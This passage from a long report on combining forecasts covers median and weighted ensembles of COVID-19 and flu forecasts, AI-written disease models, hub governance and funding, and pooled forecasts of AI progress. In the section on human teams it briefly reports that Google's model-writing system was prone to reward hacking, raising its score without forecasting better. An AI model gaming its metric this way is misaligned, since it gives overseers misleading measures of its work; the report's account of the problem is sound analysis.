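| Model B | 120 | 5 | 110 to 130 |
| Quantile average | 110 | 7.5 | 95 to 125 |
| Linear opinion pool | 110 | 12.7 | 84 to 128 |

Both methods give a mean of 110, but the linear pool is much wider. Its variance is 162.5, of which 62.5 is the average of the two models' variances and 100 is the variance of their centres around 110. The width of the quantile average doesn't reflect the gap between the centres. The quantile average is a single bell curve that peaks at 110, while the linear pool has one hump near 100 and a taller one near 120.

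The choice depends on why the models disagree. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, quantile averaging makes sense because the gap between their centres is mostly noise. If they rest on rival assumptions, one of which is probably wrong, a planner needs to see both possibilities. According to Shandross and colleagues, linear pools of short-term disease forecasts tend to be too wide. For longer-range COVID-19 projections, where individual models were more overconfident, a linear pool that trimmed extreme values did best.

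A yes-or-no event has no quantiles, so its linear pool is the average of the forecasters' probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 39%, the pool gives 20%. That figure is useful for a bet, but it hides a disagreement that a government might want to investigate.

### Why hubs use the median

The US hub took the mean of its teams' quantiles until July 2020 and then switched to the median. If five teams forecast 380, 400, 410, 430 and 40,000 deaths, the mean is 8,324 and the median is 410. The median would still be 410 if the fifth team had forecast 500.

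In mid-February 2021, the latest data for Ohio contained a huge spike in deaths, which the data provider moved back to earlier dates within a week. Teams' forecasts from the uncorrected data differed by several orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that mean and median ensembles scored about the same in most weeks, but that one extreme submission occasionally made the mean fail badly.

In July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid rise in cases at the start of the Delta wave. A lone forecast like that barely moves the median of all the models, even when it is right. Removing outliers before taking a mean would have the same problem, since a correct warning of exponential growth can look like a software error. Medians of case forecasts also tended to be lower than means, which hurt calibration because the forecasts were already too low. The median is still the better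 default for an official forecast that hospitals read every week, but a hub should also publish the individual forecasts so readers can see outliers and ask about them.

### Should better forecasters count for more?

It seems wasteful to give a model with a poor record the same influence as one with an excellent record. Ray and colleagues tested an alternative in which a model's weight depended on its relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks:

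$$\text{weight} \propto e^{-\theta \times \text{relative WIS}}$$

The number θ controls how strongly past accuracy affects a model's weight. When θ is 0, all models get equal weight. When θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a model at 1.0. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks. They used only the ten models that had recently performed best and took the weighted median of their forecasts, the value with half the total weight on either side.

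Weighting the models beat equal weights for both cases and deaths while the researchers were developing the method, up to April 2021. They then fixed the rules and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still helped for US deaths, where it beat the plain median in nearly every week, but it made US case forecasts worse. In Europe, it made forecasts of both cases and deaths worse.

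For deaths, a few models such as UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm were consistently good, so past accuracy was a useful guide to future accuracy. For cases, the weighted ensemble did well until the leading model, LNQ-ens1, dropped out. Most of the weight then moved to Karlen-pypm, which had the best scores in July because it had predicted the Delta wave's rise early. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. Much the same happened during the Omicron wave, when another model gained weight for predicting the rise just before it missed the peak.

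In Europe, choosing the ten best models overall also left some countries with very few forecasts to combine, because about half the teams covered only a few countries.

The US hub began weighting the models in its death forecasts in November 2021. In January 2022 it limited any one model to 30% of the weight, after a retrospective analysis showed that a cap of 20% or 30% would have greatly improved the weighted case forecasts around peaks. That analysis is weaker evidence than Ray and colleagues' test on new forecasts, because they chose the cap after seeing the outcomes.

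Becker and colleagues also found no consistent gain from picking the models with the best scores over the past four weeks. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In theory the right weights should beat equal ones, but in practice equal weights often do as well or better. The usual explanation is that a short record gives only a noisy estimate of which forecaster is best, and the resulting errors in the weights cancel out the benefit of unequal weighting.

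Weights might work better if they depended on the state of the epidemic instead of last month's scores. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* reports an ensemble that ranked models separately for different rates of transmission and beat standard ensembles. The outbreaks were simulated, though, and began with everyone susceptible. A new hub has no long record of scores, so it should start with an unweighted median and add weights only once the same few models have scored best for a long time.

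### How much does one model add?

A leaderboard ranks models by their own accuracy, which is a poor guide to how much they improve an ensemble. Suppose Model A's errors have a variance of 1, and it can be averaged with one of two other models. The first is a near-duplicate with the same accuracy, and its errors have a correlation of 0.95 with Model A's. The second has 50% more squared error, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with Model A's. Averaging Model A with the less accurate model gives a squared error of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the near-duplicate.

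To improve the pool, a forecast has to be reasonably accurate as well as different from the others. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.2, the new model stops helping once its squared error is more than about 2.4 times Model A's.

*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) proposed measuring a model's importance as the change in the ensemble's score when the model is included. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) implements this measure in software that works with the hubs' file format. Its simplest method is to leave one model out, recalculate the ensemble and compare the scores. A second method, based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, repeats the comparison for every possible combination of the other models and averages the results. With either method, a negative score means that the model made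 the ensemble worse.

The two methods can disagree sharply about duplicates. Suppose the ensemble is a plain average of Model A, its near-duplicate and the mediocre model.

| Model | Squared error alone | Gain when added to the other two | Average gain over all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Near-duplicate | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Mediocre but different | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

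If Model A is removed, its duplicate remains and the ensemble hardly changes, so the leave-one-out score gives each of them almost no credit. The average over all combinations also includes cases where the duplicate is missing, and in those cases Model A is very valuable. The leave-one-out score shows which team a hub could do without this week, but the all-combinations score is more useful to a hub that expects to lose teams.

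Fox and colleagues found that ensembles did better when their members were chosen for how well they had performed together rather than individually. Ensembles of the models with the best individual records beat a random ensemble of the same size 63% of the time, while those chosen for their combined performance did so 88% of the time. Choosing by combined performance requires a long record of forecasts from the same teams, which a young hub won't have.

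Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to publish each model's contribution next to its accuracy. That would give teams a reason to look for new data instead of copying the leader. But a team could also raise its contribution score by being different for its own sake, and its score could fall because another team submitted a similar model. A hub could avoid most of these problems by publishing both numbers and basing no prize on contribution alone.

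### Disease models written by AI

Until recently, people had to build every additional model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that automates much of that work. A user supplies a task, data and a score to optimise. A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs and scores it. The system then picks one of the programs written so far and has the language model rewrite it. It picks high-scoring programs more often but also returns to ones it has seldom tried. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

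ERA also uses ideas from models that people built. Aygün and colleagues gave it short public descriptions of eight models from the US COVID-19 hub, and it wrote its own version of each. They then had it combine the ideas behind pairs of models, and 11 of the 26 hybrids scored better than both of the models they combined. They reported that in a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 admissions had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble.

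That 11% advantage came from an unfair comparison. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, point out that ERA used hospital counts that included later corrections, while the hub's teams had only the first reports. Where corrections changed the latest count by no more than 1%, ERA and the hub's ensemble scored the same. Where they changed it by more than 25%, ERA had 31% less error. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, produced a fifth of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that ERA roughly matched the ensemble, which they still consider impressive.

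Google next tested its AI system on forecasts submitted before the outcomes existed, so they couldn't benefit from later corrections. It began submitting weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and soon added COVID-19 and RSV. By February 2026, CDC (2026) was including Google's flu ensemble in its weekly charts alongside university teams' forecasts. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of models written by the AI system consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for all three diseases over the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk, who had criticized the earlier result, call the new one convincing.

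Nicholas Reich, one of the paper's six authors, also runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (Google Research, 2026) describes him as a consultant on the project. This overlap is less worrying because the result depends on dated forecasts and a published scoring rule rather than his judgement, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

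Between the two tests, Google switched from choosing a single model for each period to combining several. Pooling still helped even when the same system had written all the models.

### What is left for human teams?

A handful of good models captures most of the accuracy gained by pooling, so accuracy alone was already a weak reason to have dozens of human teams. It is weaker now that one system can write many competitive models. A health department that only wanted accurate forecasts in an ordinary winter could reasonably use Google's ensemble. But one season is a short record, and the rankings of COVID-19 models changed a great deal from one phase of the pandemic to the next. The RSV results are somewhat reassuring about new diseases, since Martinson and colleagues say the system worked despite having very little past data, but an RSV season is still much more familiar than a new pandemic.

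The stronger argument for keeping other teams is that models from one source may fail in the same way. Martinson and colleagues describe their models as methodologically diverse, but models built in different ways can still make the same errors if they learn from the same data and are optimized for the same score. The researchers also found that their system was prone to reward hacking (raising its score without forecasting better) unless it measured errors on a logarithmic scale. Such a flaw could affect every model the system writes, and averaging the models would not remove it.

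When AI makes models easy to produce, one source can also dominate the median. The median protects an ensemble from one extreme submission, but if 21 of 40 submissions came from the same AI system, it would always lie within the range of that system's forecasts. A hub that accepts AI-written models should therefore combine all those from one source into a single entry before pooling them with the rest. Ray and colleagues suggested something similar for groups of similar models built by people.

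A human team can help most by bringing information that the other forecasters lack. Australia's forecasters caught the BA.5 wave early because a state gave them genetic data, and an AI system could have used the same data if someone had shared it. A team with access to a hospital network, a laboratory or a wastewater programme could lower the correlation among the pool's forecasts. Another team fitting a new model to the same public counts probably would not, however skilled its members are. A hub that can support only five or six teams should choose them by the information they can get.

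## How were the hubs governed and funded?

A small staff at a university or a public health agency ran each hub. Forecasters at dozens of other institutions did most of the modelling and usually found their own funding. The staff set the questions and the rules, but the forecasters were volunteers and could leave. The hubs also depended on hospitals and health departments for data. The most serious interruption to that data came in 2024, when US hospitals no longer had to report their COVID-19 admissions.

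### Who decided what

Nicholas Reich leads the university laboratory that launched the US COVID-19 hub with the CDC. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a small group of academics and students maintained it. They checked the files and built the ensembles with the CDC, which chose what to publish on its own website.

FluSight has always belonged to the CDC. Becker and colleagues note that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) used the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble in its public statements. In autumn 2024, ECDC merged that hub into RespiCast, which it funds and leads, with technical help from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Italy.

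| Decision | US COVID-19 hub, 2020–24 | FluSight | RespiCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | University laboratory and CDC | CDC, after consulting forecasters and health officials | ECDC and its partners |
| Entry | Any team with a valid file | Any team that registers a model | Any team with a valid file |
| Ensemble | Eligible files, after some checks on their values | Models that teams put forward | All valid files |
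| Official forecasts | Laboratory and CDC | CDC | ECDC |
| Power to stop publication | Laboratory and CDC, separately | CDC | ECDC |

The laboratory and the CDC could each stop publishing a forecast without the other. When the laboratory cut back its official case forecasts in September 2021, the CDC kept posting them until December because it had its own ensemble and its own rules for how far ahead to forecast. The laboratory then kept collecting teams' case forecasts until February 2023. This was sensible because researchers could see whether the forecasts improved without officials relying on them.

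The COVID-19 Forecast Hub accepted odd-looking forecasts into its dataset, but its organisers had to decide which ones to leave out of the ensemble. According to the rules on the hub's website, they excluded any model that gave more than a 10% chance that cumulative deaths would fall over the next week, which should be impossible. Until late July 2020, they also checked the death forecasts by eye.

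From February 2021, the organisers included a model's forecast of hospital admissions only if its average for the coming week was within four standard deviations of the past week's average. If a state had averaged 100 admissions a day with a standard deviation of 10, they would have left out any model that predicted an average of more than 140. Like any rule for removing outliers, this one could exclude correct warnings as well as faulty submissions. The organisers revised it four times in its first ten weeks and dropped it in July 2021.

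FluSight lets each team decide, before its first forecast, whether its model should count towards the ensemble, so a team can try out an experimental model in public without affecting the official forecast. The CDC chooses and ranks the targets. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* ranks weekly hospital admissions first, followed by the share of emergency visits due to flu, the direction of change in admissions, and the timing and height of the season's peak. All of these targets are optional. Since 2017, the CDC has regularly brought state epidemiologists and forecasters together to discuss accuracy, problems and possible new targets.

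European organisers had less choice of what to forecast, because they needed data that many countries reported. ECDC's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that RespiCast favours indicators with good coverage across countries and over time. Flu-like illness meets that standard, although a hospital manager might prefer a forecast of admissions.

### The rules teams had to follow

Open entry was manageable because the rules were public and software enforced most of them. In a hub built with hubverse, the administrators write the rules into configuration files that anyone can read. Kerr and colleagues describe the most important file, which lists the targets, locations, horizons, dates of each round and permitted forms of forecast. When a team uploads a forecast, software compares it with this file and reports any mismatch. Teams can run the same check on their computers before the deadline. The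 repository keeps every old version of the file, so anyone can see what the administrators changed and when.

A common deadline stops teams from gaining an advantage by waiting for newer data. FluSight and the CDC's current COVID-19 hub both close at 11pm Eastern Time on Wednesdays, the day the CDC releases its preliminary count of the previous week's hospital admissions. According to the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, teams will get at least a week's notice of any change to the deadline.

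The original COVID-19 hub was more lenient at first, occasionally accepting late forecasts. After January 2021 it refused them, with two exceptions. A team that found a bug could replace its forecast if it stated publicly that it had used only data available when it made the original. A new team could add past forecasts if it had public evidence of when it made them. Cramer and colleagues report that the hub kept both the old and the corrected files. From February 2021 the organisers marked the exact version of the repository used for each week's ensemble, so other researchers could rebuild it.

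The rule on describing models was too weak. Each team had to summarise its method in at most 200 characters, about two lines of text, and a fuller account was optional. Moss and colleagues point out that the American and European hubs both later had trouble explaining why some models did better than others, partly because the descriptions gave so little detail. Requiring a page from every team would have added little to the forecasters' work.

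Licences determined who could use the forecasts. The original US hub let teams choose their own licence but encouraged them to allow any use that credited them, because a non-commercial licence would have prevented private vaccine makers from using the forecasts. Teams that submit to the CDC's current hub must waive their copyright.

The organisers also maintained a baseline, which they added for cases and deaths in May 2020, a month after the launch. The hospital ensemble began in December 2020 but had no baseline until September 2021, the month the organisers withdrew their longer-range hospital forecasts. An earlier baseline would have made the weakness of those forecasts easier to spot.

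Teams received credit for taking part, including joint authorship. Cramer and colleagues' paper on the dataset lists 199 affiliations, including Google, Walmart, the US Army's engineers and a high school in Maryland. Academics value publications, which cost a hub almost nothing. The drawback is that forecasters end up co-authoring studies that evaluate their own forecasts, as happened in Europe and Australia.

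### Who runs the shared software?

Kerr and colleagues describe five roles in a hub. An administrator sets the questions and manages submissions, and a modeller sends in forecasts. An analyst combines or evaluates the forecasts. A stakeholder, such as a health official or a member of the public, uses the results. A developer works on the software.

Some people hold several of these roles at once. CDC staff administer FluSight, build its baseline and ensemble, evaluate the forecasts and use them. Reich's laboratory ran the COVID-19 hub and now submits its own model, Flusion, to FluSight. UMass-MechBayes, the best single model of COVID-19 deaths, came from the same university as the COVID-19 hub. Nothing suggests that the organisers favoured it, and time stamps and automatic scoring would have made favouritism hard to hide. But a hub on a more contentious subject would probably need to separate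 the people who write the questions from those who compete on them.

The developers govern hubverse through a Coding Council. According to the Consortium of Infectious Disease Modeling Hubs' *How to contribute*, the council is whichever community members attend its online meetings. They normally decide by consensus. If they can't agree, the question goes to a three-member Steering Committee, which the community elects each July for a one-year term. The members elected in July 2024 came from the US forecast hub, the University of Pittsburgh and the software firm R-RSE. People who run hubs or are thinking of starting one also have a monthly call, and the developers meet in most other weeks.

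Open attendance is simple and gives newcomers a voice, although it favours people whose employers pay for their time. It suits a council that decides how the software develops, while each hub still chooses its own targets. It would be a poor way to settle a dispute over how to score a forecast, because the outcome would depend on who turned up.

### Open entry or invited teams

Open entry brought in far more teams than any agency would have hired. Moss and colleagues cite 67 teams for the US case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021 and 48 for the European hub's first year. Sherratt and colleagues, who organised the European hub, also recruited teams by contacting known forecasting groups in Europe and the US and advertising through ECDC's network.

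However, a hub can't tell volunteers what to work on. In a typical week, 37 of the US hub's main models forecast new deaths and 30 forecast cases, but only 11 forecast hospital admissions, though hospitals arguably needed those forecasts most.

Australia instead relied on its four contracted teams, about three of which contributed to a typical ensemble. The teams did their weekly review on a private discussion board, then met to reach a consensus. If a state's data had serious problems they couldn't fix, they published no ensemble forecast for that state that week.

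The contract gave the teams access to records that an open hub could not have shared with everyone. They worked from anonymised lists of individual cases, which included the date symptoms began if a health department had recorded it. They could ask the officials who managed the data about anything strange. Several members sat on important public health committees, so they could explain to decision-makers why a forecast looked as it did, whereas an official reading the median of 40 models has nobody to ask for an explanation.

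The small group was vulnerable to absences, though. Some teams sent nothing over Christmas 2021, when Omicron was spreading, because their staff were on leave. In such weeks each remaining model has more influence, since removing one model from three changes an ensemble much more than removing one from 40. The group also left out implausible results, which carried the same risk as the US hub's test for hospital admissions.

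There are also intermediate arrangements. Several hubs use hubverse with private repositories, including those in North Carolina and Paraguay and one shared by Australia and New Zealand. Since four to six good models provide most of the gain in accuracy, an agency could pay about five teams to forecast every week and let anyone else join. Paying some teams would ensure forecasts during holidays such as Christmas, and open entry would allow contributions from teams the agency hadn't thought to invite.

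### Who paid

The full cost of a hub is hard to work out because the organisers' budget covers only a small part of the work. The CDC was paying the US COVID-19 hub's founders before the pandemic. In September 2019 it named Reich's laboratory as one of two Influenza Forecasting Centers of Excellence, each with an award of about $3 million over five years. The other was at Carnegie Mellon University. When COVID-19 arrived, the CDC could therefore turn to people who had worked with it on FluSight since 2015. Advertising a grant and hiring a team in April 2020 would have taken much longer. Researchers in Reich's laboratory also had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health.

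Much larger sums came later. The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics began with $200 million from the pandemic relief law of 2021. In September 2023 it announced $262.5 million over five years for a network of 13 universities and other organisations. This money was meant to develop forecasting tools and help health departments use them, so it is a poor guide to what a hub costs.

In Europe, ECDC funded the hub and at least two of the people who evaluated it. Sherratt and colleagues list many other sources of funding for the forecasters. One group at the University of Virginia had money from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the CDC, Google, a US defence agency and its state health department. Other teams relied on the Polish science ministry, the Spanish health ministry, the region of Lombardy or the internal research budget of Los Alamos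 National Laboratory.

Some people contributed without institutional backing. One RespiCast contributor, who uses a general forecasting model called Chronos-2, states on its website that the work is done "in personal capacity" and is not an official submission from Amazon's cloud business.

This patchwork made the hubs cheap for the agencies that ran them, but it meant a team could stop forecasting when its grant ended or its members moved on to other work. The number of US submissions rose into early 2021, then declined through the end of that year, while Delta spread and Omicron arrived. Losing experienced teams can reduce accuracy, since more experienced FluSight teams tended to forecast better. An agency that needs forecasts in a crisis should pay at least a few teams in quiet years too.

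### When hospitals no longer had to report

Paying forecasters does little good if the data they are forecasting stop being published. The US COVID-19 hub dropped cases as a target in February 2023 and deaths in the week of March 6, 2023, the same week that Johns Hopkins University stopped updating its counts. By the spring of 2024, the hub's only remaining target was hospital admissions.

Federal rules required hospitals to report COVID-19 admissions until the end of April 2024. Reporting became voluntary on May 1, and the hub stopped accepting forecasts the same day. The hub gave no reason in its closing notice, but it would have been difficult to keep forecasting admissions when the count depended on which hospitals chose to report.

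Suppose a model correctly predicts that hospitals will admit 1,000 patients, but the hospitals that admitted 300 of them don't report. The published count is 700, so the forecast is scored as 300 too high. A team could improve its score by predicting how many hospitals will report, but that wouldn't help anyone planning for patients. The CDC's hospital dataset includes the number of hospitals reporting each week, so analysts can at least detect a drop in reporting.

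In August 2024 the federal government announced that reporting would become compulsory again on November 1, for flu and RSV as well as COVID-19. The CDC then took over COVID-19 forecasting. It created a repository for its own hub on September 17, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The US therefore had no successor to the old hub for at least four and a half months, including that summer's COVID-19 wave. The gap affected FluSight less because it fell mostly outside the flu season.

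The CDC's hub is easier for teams to use. It has the same deadline and file format as FluSight, which the RSV Forecast Hub has also adopted, so a team can forecast COVID-19, flu and RSV with much the same code. A person must approve each new model, but the system then automatically accepts valid files from anyone the team has named. By June 2025, the hub had received forecasts from 19 models, compared with 110 in the first two years of the university's hub, when COVID-19 was an emergency.

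The takeover also removed an independent partner. The CDC now chooses the targets, supplies the target data, approves new models and runs the repository. When the CDC lost confidence in case forecasts, Reich's university laboratory kept collecting them. If the CDC stopped collecting forecasts now, no university laboratory would be in place to continue. Someone else could copy the archive and start again, because the files are public and free of copyright, but they would still need the hospital data.

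### What the cuts of 2025 and 2026 did

Leaving control to one agency, the CDC, became riskier when the Trump administration began cutting it. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that the CDC lost 30% of its workforce. The employees' union counted 95 new hires from January to July 2026, about one for every six people laid off or placed on leave. It also counted roughly 50 programmes with money from Congress but few staff to spend it. The health department replied that the CDC was still meeting its critical responsibilities and was hiring strategically.

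The programmes that ABC News describes deal with health problems such as smoking, sickle cell disease and epilepsy. The hubs kept going, and about 30 teams sent FluSight forecasts each week in the 2025–26 season. The hubs' design probably helped, because outside teams do most of the modelling and software checks most of the files. A hub therefore needs far fewer staff than a programme that collects data or treats patients.

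The data were more vulnerable. In September 2025 the health department indefinitely paused a CDC project that would have published real-time information on 127 diseases, according to the Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025). Jennifer Layden, who had led the CDC's data office, described the pause as one of many difficulties that year. "We lost a lot of staff and we couldn't rehire," she said.

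A few weeks later the federal government shut down over its budget, and the CDC stopped releasing its data on emergency visits. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which forecasts flu for cities, was due to open on November 19. Its organisers announced that if the shutdown continued, they would open with New York City alone and add the other places once the federal data returned. The shutdown ended a week before the opening date.

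FluSight had prepared a different fallback. That autumn it added emergency visits as a target, partly so that the CDC could switch its public forecasts to them if the hospital data changed or the forecasts became unreliable. This would help if hospitals stopped reporting admissions again, but not much in a shutdown, because both sets of data reach forecasters through the CDC. Data from a different supplier, such as a city or a state, would be a more robust backup.

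### How the CDC graded its own outlook

Each August the CDC also publishes an outlook for the coming respiratory disease season, separate from the hub forecasts, and later publicly compares it with what happened. For 2025–26, the agency expected the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20% of the previous season's. The rates below, in weekly admissions per 100,000 people, come from the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

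| Disease | Expected peak, relative to 2024–25 | 2024–25 peak | 2025–26 peak | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | Within 20% | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% |
| COVID-19 | Within 20%, or higher | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% |
| RSV | Within 20% | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% |

The combined forecast and the CDC's expectation of a moderate flu season were right, but the COVID-19 forecast was badly wrong. The agency had repeated it in December, weeks before a peak less than half as high as the previous year's. It admits the error and suggests several explanations, including immunity from a large summer wave and the absence of a new variant that could evade immunity. It adds that hospitals may have tested or reported less, which could explain part of the fall.

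An agency that publishes its mistakes in this way gives people a reason to trust it. But an outlook that calls something "likely" without giving a probability is much harder to score than a FluSight forecast. The CDC also scored its RSV outlook generously. It described the fall as "approximately 20%" and counted the outlook as correct, although the published rates imply a fall of 23%, a difference that rounding can't explain. The difference would hardly matter to a hospital, but an outside scorer applying the CDC's own range would have recorded a miss.

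## How well do pooled forecasts of AI progress perform?

Pooled forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to test results that AI systems reached within three years, and pooling could not fix this because most of them had erred in the same direction. Forecasts in a survey about 2025 were more accurate on test scores, but the pooled forecast of AI companies' revenue was too low.

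The track record of pooled forecasts of AI progress is short, and most of it comes from one tournament, one expert panel and one yearly survey. There is far more evidence on general questions, such as those about elections, petrol prices and company news. ForecastBench and Metaculus's bot tournaments, which compare AI forecasters with people, use these general questions. Their scores are a good guide to choosing the members of a pool, but a high score doesn't show that a forecaster can predict AI progress.

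### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

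Four of the outcomes were results on AI tests. Three were results on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
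|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress should be faster than a well-calibrated group expects about as often as it is slower. Over many questions, the probability the group assigned to progress at least as fast as what occurred should therefore average about 50%. Both groups' averages were far below that.

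Four results are a small sample, and they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because the same general improvement in language models raised all of them. The Olympiad question makes the averages look a little worse than they should. Forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if the win came early. Without this question, the averages are still low, at 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

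Errors like these, all in the same direction, are the shared bias in the error formula, which adding more forecasters doesn't remove. An organiser who corrected for it by raising every forecast of technical progress would have made the same forecasters' predictions about climate technology worse, because those were already much too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

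Across all 38 questions, pooling forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 84th percentile. Choosing among groups of participants mattered much less, since the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same overall. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

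Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast of the 169 people beat the no-change rule, but it did no better than the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

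The comparison with trends covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so it doesn't show that extending trends beats human forecasters on AI in particular. There was also no earlier series of wins to extend for the first Olympiad gold. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI hub needs a tougher baseline than the COVID-19 hub's, which assumed no change. Test scores rise nearly every year, so almost any forecaster can beat that assumption. A line through past scores would be a better baseline, because a pool that can't beat it adds little.

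### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is closer to a forecast hub. It began in the summer of 2025 and surveys much the same people every month, in rounds called waves. The panellists give probabilities or quantiles and explain their reasons in writing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

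Unlike FluSight, LEAP asks different questions in each wave, and many of them concern 2030 or 2040, so it will take years to build a track record that can be scored. But some early results are already informative.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
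| Longest software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |

The programming forecast was the worse of the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost immediately reached a score that the median expert had expected to come five years later. But the test was small. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, it contained 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The previous leading models had solved one each and three between them. A few lucky solutions could change such a score a lot, but the forecast for 2026 was still much too low.

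A government that saw only the median would also have missed a group that expected much faster progress. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030. The experts were similarly divided over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that carry a prize. Their median probability was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

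Some of the low mathematics forecasts reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Many panellists thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible, so the experts may have been less sceptical about AI than their median suggests.

The software forecast uses a measure from METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The record for an AI model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' median implied that the record would double about every seven months. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's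 Mythos model that more than doubled the record and so already exceeded the public's forecast.

These results probably exaggerate how badly the panel has done. When a question asks for the best score by a certain date, a forecast can prove too low before that date but can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. Early results from any such panel will therefore include too many underestimates. A fair test would score every question due on a given date, including those where little happened.

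### Did the panel change its mind?

Nine months after the first wave, LEAP repeated its question about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by about half. The superforecasters had also been the more sceptical group in 2022. Of the 264 people, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

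In the same wave, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

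The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance would move the date by which agreement is as likely as not to the late 2050s, assuming the median answers are consistent with each other. Neither date has been tested. The panel's errors on programming scores give a reason to suspect that its long-range medians may share the same bias, but they don't show how wrong it is about 2050.

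### A yearly survey with earlier timelines

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest, a website about AI progress, run a survey that can be scored much sooner. At the start of each year, forecasters predict test scores, company revenue and public opinion by the end of that year. The 2025 survey had 413 forecasters, and the pooled forecast for each question was the median of their individual median forecasts.

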